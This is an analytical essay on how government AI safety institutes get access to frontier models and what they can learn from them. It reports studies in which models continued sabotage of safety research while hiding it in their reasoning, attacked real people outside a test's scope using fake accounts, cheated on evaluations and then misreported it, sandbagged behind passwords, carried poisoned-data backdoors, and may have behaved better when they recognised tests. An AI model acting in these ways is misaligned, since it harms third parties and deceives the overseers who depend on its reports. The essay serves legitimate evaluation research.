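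It is less clear who decides what gets published. UK AISI is a government body, so it formally answers to ministers, not to the companies. Whether a developer can demand changes to a draft, or a delay, depends on the terms on which it lends the model. NIST's announcement of the CAISI agreements does not mention publication. It would be reasonable to let a developer remove trade secrets, and also to let it hold back a finding for a limited time while it fixes the flaw, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers.

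In the United States, the government is currently a bigger obstacle to publication than the companies are. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and the administration has declined to release its framework for testing new models, so the public hears about CAISI's work from the companies it tests. Anthropic reported in June that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That may well be true, but readers who want to know what the researchers tried, and what they would have counted as a failure, have only the company's summary.

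The launch publicity for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had worked in a similar way. According to Quartz, Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI and outside organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the models, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The statement was useful to the company and may have been accurate. If a company makes too much of a testing body's results, the body can correct the emphasis only if it publishes those results itself.

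Anthropic's June promises included a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. This would help CAISI, whose budget is tiny compared with what the companies spend on computing. CAISI would also rely on Anthropic for computing as well as for the model. This need not corrupt anybody, but Anthropic could withdraw the computing too.

The companies have their own reasons to keep lending their models, which gives government bodies some protection against losing access. UK AISI finds flaws that the companies would rather fix before an attacker uses them, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-deployment work with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. RUSI suggests that early-access arrangements with the US government may also be commercially valuable, because a company that officials trust is better placed to win contracts. A developer that withdrew its models after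 every bad report would lose these benefits, and people would probably guess why.

RUSI also observes that developers are reluctant to give the European Union's AI Office voluntary access to general-purpose models because it is a regulator, though it can demand access by law. If so, UK AISI gets so much access partly because it has so little power over the companies. Britain would gain something by giving the institute legal powers, but developers might then give it only the access the law required.

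Narayan, at least, was still willing to criticise the AI companies after access returned. According to Butcher, the minister was due to give a speech in London on 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's report, arguing that the companies must strengthen their security and cannot be left to regulate themselves. This is easier for a minister to say than for the institute's staff, who have to work with the companies.

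### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November 2026 UK AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks of advanced AI. The next day Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that, from his conversations with the institute and the heads of the AI companies, it looked as though AI development might soon involve little or no human work. He called this a tipping point, after which AI could improve itself in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. The Prime Minister's Office said he had asked the institute to publish its letter that afternoon.

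In this case, the institute's advice became public because the prime minister wanted it to. The advice was useful to Burnham because Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he hopes to negotiate an agreement on AI safety there. One of the agreement's four proposed principles is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. UK AISI was to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

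How much the institute can contribute depends on the companies, whereas the government's physicists at Hanford in 1944 could read the instruments themselves. Assessing a claim that AI is close to building its successors largely requires knowing how much of the research inside a few firms their models already do, and how well staff can check it. On the Saturday before the committee hearing, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and asked both what they were seeing in their own research. Burnham was due to speak to Altman afterwards.

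Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation of their models.

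## What can be learned from a developer's model at each level of access

UK AISI can advise Burnham well only if it learns enough from the companies' models. The argument's third premise, that learning depends on design authority, implies that it will struggle. But access to a model comes in degrees. Some testers use the same chatbot as everyone else. A tester could in principle also hold the weights, read the training records and watch the company's own staff use the model. UK AISI's access is usually somewhere in between, depending on what each developer permits.

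Researchers often sort access to a developer's model into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends the model questions and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of what happens inside the model, and white-box access adds a full view. People use these labels inconsistently, so it is clearer to ask what a tester may do. For example, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, count training data as part of white-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts it in a separate category, "outside-the-box". That category also includes further training of the model by the tester, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats as grey-box.

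It is hard to tell whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, so this question can show the value of each extra permission. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced emissions. A language model could do the same without being programmed to, because its training data probably includes a good deal about AI testing and many test scenarios look artificial. If it behaves better when it detects signs of a test, a good test result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

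### The public service

Anyone with an account can find out how a model responds to almost any kind of question by asking enough such questions. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that the way users phrase their messages affects how much a model flatters or agrees with them. In June it published a five-language test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. Testers can study both questions using only prompts and replies.

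For some purposes, asking a model more questions helps more than seeing its internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that predict which of two categories a case belongs to. They then trained an automated auditor to estimate how far each classifier's average predictions differed between two groups, a common measure of unfairness. They varied the number of questions the auditor could ask, the auditor's size and how much of the classifier it could see. More questions and a larger auditor improved the estimates more than deeper access did. Small classifiers are very different from frontier models, but the result is evidence against a version of the third premise in which outsiders learn nothing useful.

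A customer sees the combined behaviour of the model and the filters the company puts around it. If the service refuses a request, the customer often cannot tell whether the model or a filter was responsible. The company can also change either of them from one day of testing to the next.

To check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a customer could write the same task twice, once as an obvious test and once as ordinary work. Worse behaviour in the ordinary version would be good evidence that it does. Equal behaviour would be ambiguous, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests. The customer has no transcripts of real use to copy, so the ordinary version will probably not be very realistic.

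### Early access and the sabotage study

Testers who get a model before launch ask the same kinds of question as a customer, and the company can still act on the answers. But they have no public use of the model to compare against.

UK AISI, in collaboration with Anthropic, used early access of this kind for *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026. AI companies increasingly use their models to help with safety research, so a model that quietly sabotaged this work could make later models less safe. UK AISI tested pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, and two existing models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

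The institute wrote 297 scenarios in which the model worked as a research agent inside an AI company and had to complete a whole task without human help. The scenarios varied the purpose and method of the research, and whether it threatened the model's continued operation. Other AI models graded the transcripts and people reviewed them. None of the four models sabotaged the research unprompted. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview almost never refused to help, although earlier models often had.

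A test that finds no sabotage does not rule out rare sabotage. If a model sabotaged one task in a hundred, the institute could run each of the 297 scenarios once and still see no sabotage about 5 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 297). That calculation assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

In another set of tests, the institute gave each model the record of a task in which an AI had already begun to sabotage the research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4 per cent, Opus 4.6 3 per cent, and Opus 4.7 never. When Mythos Preview carried on from a record that included reasoning about sabotage, its private reasoning and its outward account of the work disagreed in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute needed the models' reasoning text as well as early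 access to measure this disagreement.

All four models could reliably tell the scenarios from records of real use when the institute asked them to. They may not notice a test unasked, but they might, so the institute cannot rule out the Volkswagen explanation, that the models behaved well because they detected the test. An earlier round, which covered GPT-5, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, found no sabotage but had the same problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) acknowledges that a model might sabotage research only when highly confident that nobody would catch it.

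Some gaps in what an evaluator can learn would remain even with a complete copy of the model. UK AISI measured Mythos Preview's hacking ability on simulated networks that had no active defenders, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. To find that out, it needed simulated networks with active defenders.

### A version with weaker safeguards

Like CAISI, UK AISI can test some models with their safety filters switched off. It did so in the July 2026 cyber tests, in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets.

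UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models had to solve a security challenge on simulated networks. The institute wanted to compare a new network with one it already had. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 19 actions in total.

Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, in the nine runs in which it overstepped. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, accounted for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5 overstepped in about 21 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3 per cent. The other five models did not overstep in any of their 44 runs.

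These percentages are less precise than they look. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single agent. That agent also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going outside the permitted scope. That mistake explains only part of the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

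The institute removed the filters, so it learned about the model but cannot say from these runs how often the same thing would happen in ordinary use of the product, with the filters on. It notes that the public cannot buy the models in the configurations it tested.

The incident also complicates the question about test recognition. Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise, so believing it was in a test may have made its behaviour worse. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two suspicions a model may have. If it suspects that its surroundings are simulated, it may do things it would avoid in the real world, and testers will overestimate the danger. A model that suspects somebody is checking whether it behaves well may instead hold back, which leads testers to underestimate the danger. In August the institute could not yet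 say how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

### Reasoning text and logs

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. Companies often give customers only a summary of it, or nothing. Testers who can read the full text may learn whether a model failed a task or declined to do it, and how it interpreted its situation. The transcript of a run also records each action, so testers can compare what the model wrote with what it did.

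UK AISI relied on such records for its study of cheating, published in July 2026, a week before it discovered the cyber incident. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, cheating means reaching a goal by an action that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task. An automated monitor read the models' transcripts from the institute's cyber tests and marked the cheating. All five models cheated in some runs, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates:

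| Model | Share of runs in which it tried to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1 per cent (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1 per cent |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8 per cent |

The monitor probably missed some cases, so the institute treats these rates as minimums. If the other models had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, chance could easily explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but it would be a poor explanation for the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview.

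The institute then asked the models about what they had done. They did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. They often cheated without writing anything about it in their reasoning, so the reasoning text was not a reliable guide either. Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the action in question. UK AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the analysis because it did not have full access to their reasoning.

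Access to reasoning text seems to have improved during 2026, at least for this one institute. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* reported that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, received this text. By October, Järviniemi and colleagues had the full text for every model they analysed in their follow-up to the July incident.

For that follow-up, the researchers copied the situation just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text, software periodically replaces the record of its work on long tasks with a summary. The researchers added up to sixteen clarifications to this summary, for example that the maintainer (the person who looks after the software project) was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue, with another AI system simulating the responses to its actions so that it could not reach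 anybody real. They ran 25 trials at each of nine settings, from no clarifications to sixteen.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people and was out of scope. But with all sixteen clarifications, it still attacked in all 25 trials. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25. Five of the other six models in the main comparison also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause real harm.

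The reasoning text contained some clues to why. Mythos 5 often concluded, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues collected fifteen bad arguments like this, all for the conclusion that the target was not real, and they call this motivated reasoning.

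They also ran eight models through a hundred new simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Share that reached this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60 per cent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32 per cent |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7 per cent |
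| Opus 5 | 500 | 1 per cent |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3 per cent |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0 |

The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since it reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring than it looks, because the reason it gave for stopping was usually a practical obstacle. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack harmful or out of scope.

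This is the first level that offers some direct evidence about test recognition. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2 per cent of runs, but when researchers asked afterwards, it identified that purpose in 45 per cent of cases. The newer Claude models raised the possibility much more often and behaved much better. They may be better models, or merely better at spotting tests. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently choose between these explanations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which is right.

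GPT-6 Astra's attack rate of 32 per cent could instead overstate what it would do on the real internet. In 89 per cent of runs, its reasoning included the correct statement that the results it was getting back were fabricated, so it may have attacked on the assumption that nobody could get hurt.

A model's reasoning text cannot settle whether recognising a test changes its behaviour, because the model might recognise a test without writing that down, or write about a test while acting for some other reason. To find out, a tester has to change how well the model recognises tests and see whether its behaviour changes too.

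### Further training by the outsider

Some developers let outsiders fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on examples the outsiders supply, usually without giving them the weights. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that ordinary prompts miss, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model could do, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. It can also show how well a safeguard withstands further training. In October 2026 UK AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but further training could undo it in some cases.

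A tester who can fine-tune a model could check whether it behaves better when it recognizes a test. The tester would train a copy of the model to treat test scenarios as ordinary work. If the copy then misbehaved more than the original, the original had probably been behaving better because it recognized the tests. But any further training might make the model behave worse, so the tester would also need to train a second copy for just as long on unrelated material, to see how much of the change came from training in general.

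UK AISI describes no experiment of this kind in its accounts of the three studies. Such an experiment would show only what UK AISI's own training did to the finished model, and the developer's earlier training would remain hidden.

### Weights and internal activity

A laboratory that holds the weights can record the activity inside the model as it works. Researchers can then train a small program, called a probe, to detect patterns in this activity, such as those that accompany lying. They can also alter a pattern and see how the model's behavior changes.

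Goyal and colleagues tested how much access to a model's internals helps an automated auditor. In one task, they trained 1,500 small classifiers, and the auditor judged whether a developer had reported a classifier's real answer to a question or substituted its answer to a different question. Internal access was decisive. In another task, the auditor had to detect lies by four large language models, the biggest of which had 72 billion weights. Access to the first internal layer helped a lot, and deeper access added little beyond that. When the auditor faced kinds of lies it had not trained on, more access sometimes didn't help.

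In one auditing game, teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. A team with the weights and the training data found the objective, but a team that could only send the model questions did not. This is the best evidence for what the third premise claims about learning, but it is only one game, and it cannot show whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

With the weights, a researcher could test directly whether recognizing a test changes the model's behavior. The researcher would look for internal activity that appears when the model faces an obvious test, weaken it, and repeat the scenario. If Opus 5.5 then began to attack, its clean record would be much less reassuring. As a control, the researcher would weaken unrelated activity by the same amount, to check that the attacks were not just a malfunction. Researchers can develop such methods on open-weight models,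 but they would need Opus 5.5's weights to run this test on it.

Companies have serious reasons to refuse to share a model's weights. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, list model theft among seven categories of security risk from outside testing. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's filters. Even a laboratory that kept the weights safe would be studying a finished model, with little idea of how it came to be that way.

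### Training data, part-trained versions and repeat runs

Training access lets a researcher see how a company trains a model, study the model part-way through, or repeat the training with something changed. Developers save versions of a model during training, and a researcher can test these to find out when a behaviour first appeared. The researcher may then find a likely cause in the training data, and could test it by repeating that stage without the suspected material.

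Suppose saved versions of a model showed attacks becoming rarer during one stage of training. If the model also became much better at spotting tests during that stage, the improvement would be suspect. The researcher could repeat the stage without the material that resembled tests and see whether attacks stayed rare. Later stages of training probably shape this behavior most, and a developer can repeat them from a saved version, which should cost much less than a complete frontier training run.

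A company can also search far more of its own records than outsiders can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four other cases in which Claude models entered real systems. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the incidents. It then widened the search to about 481 million, including records from its training environments. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is a useful check, although the reviewer was one of the company's own models.

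Anthropic has let government researchers test models at several stages of development, but no government body is known to have the training data for a closed frontier model or the right to repeat its training. A developer could grant both and still make every design decision itself, so the third premise is too strong. An outsider can discover what a model does with much less than design authority, and could investigate why with training access alone. The outsider needs design authority to make the company's next model different.

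### The company's own use

Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring exhaust on the road. For an unreleased model, the nearest equivalent to those road tests is the record of what it does while the company's own staff use it. Such records could help answer what Burnham asked Amodei and Hassabis, and could also show which systems the model can reach.

Outsiders see little of this. In July 2026 UK AISI reported early lessons from testing the monitors that frontier companies use internally. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not send questions to the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their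 report.

To find out whether a model recognises tests, a researcher would compare its conduct on similar tasks in tests and in real work. Much worse behaviour in real work would suggest that it had been recognising the tests. Real work is an imperfect control, because Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of the company's internal traffic. The records of real work also depend on monitors to detect bad behaviour, and Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did in one of the company's incidents.

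Anthropic publishes some of its conclusions about internal use. One limitation listed in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. The report also describes how Anthropic decides what to redact.

### Why training produced the behaviour

UK AISI found models that attacked strangers, cheated and continued sabotage, but it could not establish in any of the three studies why training had produced these behaviours. For Mythos 5, Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models whose reasoning settles on whatever conclusion helps to finish the task. This is plausible because Mythos 5's poor arguments all erred in the same direction, and it used them more often than less capable Claude models did. They describe their evidence as relatively indirect because they have neither information about the training nor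 the experiments that would test their suggestion.

Another possible explanation is that Mythos 5 learned to assume people were simulated because those it met in its training exercises nearly always were. Anthropic would need to change the rewards if it had rewarded finishing the task too heavily, or the exercises if those were at fault. Anthropic, but not UK AISI, could test the two explanations by training one copy with each change and comparing the copies in scenarios that neither recognised as tests.

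The other two studies stop at the same point. Since more capable models did not cheat more, UK AISI inferred that the details of training matter a lot, but it could not say which ones. It was also uncertain why Mythos Preview so often hid its sabotage. Opus 4.7 never continued sabotage, possibly because of how Anthropic trained it. The institute cannot tell whether the same training would have stopped Mythos Preview's sabotage or taught it to recognise the test.

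If a developer's next model behaves better, UK AISI has to rely on the company to explain what changed. Anthropic concludes in its *Risk Report* that its training processes are somewhat unlikely to have produced severe, widespread misbehaviour without the company knowing. An outsider would need training access to check that judgement.

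## Research that needs no developer's permission

UK AISI cannot retrain Mythos 5 to find out why it attacked strangers, but it can retrain any open-weight model, because the weights sit on its own computers and nobody can withdraw them. This gives its staff much of the freedom the Rad Lab had with a radar on its own roof, since they can inspect the model's internals, alter it and break it on purpose.

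Research that needs no developer's permission is the basis of a good reply to the argument's third premise, that learning depends on design authority. UK AISI and the researchers it funds also write testing software, draw on knowledge that only governments hold, run experiments with thousands of volunteers and prove theorems. Little of this requires a frontier company to lend a model. If such work answers most of a safety laboratory's questions, the lack of design authority over closed models hinders it fairly little.

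### How far behind the open-weight models are

The reply depends heavily on how good the open-weight models are. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases its figure of four to seven months on two sets of cyber tests. The first has 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience. On these, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The second set measures long attacks on simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. UK AISI trusts this comparison less because the second set has fewer networks than the first has tasks.

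CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which it published three weeks after the model's release, also puts GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on cyber work. Across a wider range of abilities, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

Epoch AI puts open-weight models' lag in cyber capability at six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index in October, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

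*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest estimate of the gap, using an index that combines many benchmarks. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

| Who measured | What | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months at release |
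| UK AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months at release |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months at release |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months, counted from October 2026 |
| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |

Much of the disagreement is about when to start counting. UK AISI measures the time between two releases. Epoch AI and Raschka count back from the present, so their lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, though the model had not changed. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and planned to publish the weights two weeks later, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Epoch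 AI counted back from that planned date instead of the present, its lag of six to seven months would shrink to about five, well within UK AISI's range.

The measured lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of four months on its general index in the spring of 2026, but about seven on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. In *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, the lag is four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones. This is probably because developers can train on public tests, or at least on very similar questions. If so, Raschka's three-month figure probably understates Kimi's lag slightly.

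All these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag may be longer for a government that worries about what companies run internally.

A state laboratory could at least run the best of these models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro at 3 trillion weights, which take up 3 terabytes at one byte each. Each of Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so 32 of them could hold the whole model. Running the model needs some memory beyond those 3 terabytes, and retraining all the weights needs several times that amount, but either job would leave most of the machine free. Training a comparable model from scratch would take the whole machine for years.

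### Training a flaw into a model

In December 2025 UK AISI published an experiment that it could hardly have run on a borrowed model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examined whether testers would notice a model that was sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging could make a dangerous model look harmless. A tester who suspects it in a borrowed model has no known answer to check against, so the researchers, most of them from UK AISI, made models themselves and knew whether each one was sandbagging.

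A "red team" of three or four people retrained Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B into five models. Two of them learned to hide an ability unless the question contained a password, and the other three did not hide abilities. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when it got the password. The red team could also teach the models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

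A "blue team" of similar size then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes on the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. In a second phase it had another 80 hours and could also train the models, and it classified two correctly, the same score it would have got by accusing all five.

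In the second phase, the blue team trained each sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question, and every one regained its full ability. This was a poor way to catch sandbaggers because it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. But someone testing for dangerous abilities mostly wants to know the most a model can do, whether or not it was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging.

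The researchers caution that a model that learned to obey a password may be easier to unlock than one that hides its abilities for reasons of its own. They had only ten altered models, counting a practice round, and one blue team, so they cannot say how often testers would catch a sandbagger in general. Still, the work gives UK AISI a good reason to ask closed developers for permission to fine-tune their models, which would probably help more against sandbagging than additional weeks of prompting.

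A second experiment, from October 2025, planted a flaw in models during training. UK AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on data that included documents teaching the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. UK AISI concluded that such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed. Most had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be very hard for a large model.

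Anthropic, a frontier company, was a partner in that work. But the experiment did not involve Claude, and a government laboratory with a modest share of a supercomputer could repeat it.

### Inspect and the tools around it

UK AISI's most widely useful product may be Inspect, free software for testing AI models that it released in spring 2024. Inspect gives a model tasks, lets it use tools, holds multi-turn conversations with it, and can have a second model grade the answers. It works with open-weight models and with closed models that the tester reaches through an ordinary customer account.

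Shared testing software is valuable because small choices in a test can change the result. UK AISI found that giving AI agents more computing power during a test changed both their measured ability and how fast frontier models appeared to be improving. Two laboratories that set different computing limits could therefore get different results for the same model. If both use Inspect and share their code, they can quickly find the cause.

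The institute has kept adding to it. By November 2024 it had published dozens of ready-made tests. It later added a toolkit for running agents inside sealed-off environments, a program for searching transcripts, and ControlArena, for experiments on controlling an untrustworthy AI system. In October 2026 it introduced Transect, which helps people follow what an agent did during a long task. Another recent tool, optstop, saves money by ending a test once the result is precise enough.

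Outside groups have adopted Inspect. Epoch AI runs benchmarks with it, and METR, an American group that tests AI agents, began replacing its own software with Inspect. This gives UK AISI some influence over how others measure models, including models it has never borrowed, but not over what a company does with a bad result or whether the public hears of it.

### Secrets and volunteers

Nuclear weapons are the subject on which the state most clearly knows more than the companies. Testing whether a model could help somebody build one takes hard questions and somebody who can mark the answers. The correct answers are often secret, and a precise enough question can itself reveal secret information. In 2025 the NNSA and Anthropic announced a classifier that separates worrying questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. Anthropic relied on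 the government for a list of warning signs, which the government supplied without handing over the secrets behind it. The classifier sorted about 96 per cent of cases correctly in early tests.

Holding a model's weights makes this research easier. Questions to a closed model normally go to the company's servers. A government scientist can run an open-weight model on an isolated network and ask it anything without the developer learning the question. CAISI's agreements do allow classified testing of closed models, but only while the companies cooperate.

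Britain has similar arrangements, though it describes little of the work. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* names the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a military research body, as partners. It leaves out the institute's work on "dual-use science", meaning scientific knowledge that can be used for good or harm. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, does include the headline result that models now do better than people with doctorates at solving practical laboratory problems and writing experimental protocols. Outsiders have to take the quality of the secret work on trust.

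Work on cyber security is less secret. The National Cyber Security Centre advised UK AISI on its harder simulated networks, and the institute worked with the Home Office and the police on how criminals might use AI. The institute and its government partners also wrote a large set of requests for help with crimes, including one about embezzling from an employer without triggering the company's controls. The institute ran these requests on various models to see which would answer.

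Some questions are more about people than models. Whether AI makes an unskilled person more dangerous depends on what that person can do with it, and researchers can only find that out by observing people using it. The research agenda includes studies that would give one group an AI model and another only the internet, then compare how well they do at cyber tasks.

The institute's largest published study of this kind, which appeared in *Science* in December 2025, was about political persuasion. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 people in Britain each talked with one of 19 models about political issues, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved. Models became up to 51 per cent more persuasive when trained to persuade, and up to 27 per cent more persuasive when given better instructions. Model size and personal information about the listener mattered less. Where training or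 instructions made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims less accurate.

Part of this work required open-weight models. The researchers could train a small Llama model for persuasion themselves, and it was then about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a much larger closed model from OpenAI. The state had less of an advantage than in nuclear work, since a rich university could have run the same study. The government mainly provided money, and it was not selling a chatbot of its own.

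### Theory and grants

Some problems in AI safety can be studied without a model, at least at first, such as how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, who later became UK AISI's chief scientist, proposed a method with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then his colleagues at OpenAI. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner. The judge may not be able to find a flaw in an expert's argument without help, but the other system can win by pointing it out.

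"AI Safety via Debate" supports its proposal with a result from complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that sorts problems by how much computing they need. If one expert supplies an answer with a proof, a judge who can do only a limited amount of checking can settle the problems in a class called NP, which are those with short proofs. If two experts debate perfectly, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, a class that mathematicians think is much larger than NP. PSPACE includes working out who would win many board games with perfect play.

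A known weakness of the proposal is that a dishonest debater can build an argument so long and tangled that the honest one knows it is wrong but cannot find the bad step. In 2025 Irving and two co-authors published a new form of debate and proved that it avoids this problem under certain assumptions. This work did not require access to a frontier model. The theorem does not show that training would make real models debate well enough for it to apply, which researchers can only settle by experiment.

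UK AISI has also worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. In November 2024 it published a template for arguing that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks. Researchers can write such a template without access to anyone's model, but they need extensive access to fill it in honestly.

The institute also pays outsiders to work on such problems. Its Alignment Project announced its first 60 grants in February 2026, when total funding reached £27 million, according to UK AISI. An earlier programme offered up to £200,000 per project for research on how AI affects society, and made 20 awards in April 2025. Grants let the government draw on mathematicians and economists who would not move to a government office in London, and most of them will work without a developer's help. However, the Alignment Project is not wholly independent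 of the companies, because Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among its original backers.

### Whether the results carry over

The obvious objection is that studying last spring's models may teach a laboratory little about this winter's. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network on every run they completed. The network, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberate way in for an attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the institute was already testing in July, never broke in. Anyone who had tested only Sol would have concluded that the network was safe from an AI agent working alone.

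The best open-weight models would very likely have given the same false reassurance. In October GLM-5.3 scored 11 points below GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's cyber index, a bigger gap than between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview.

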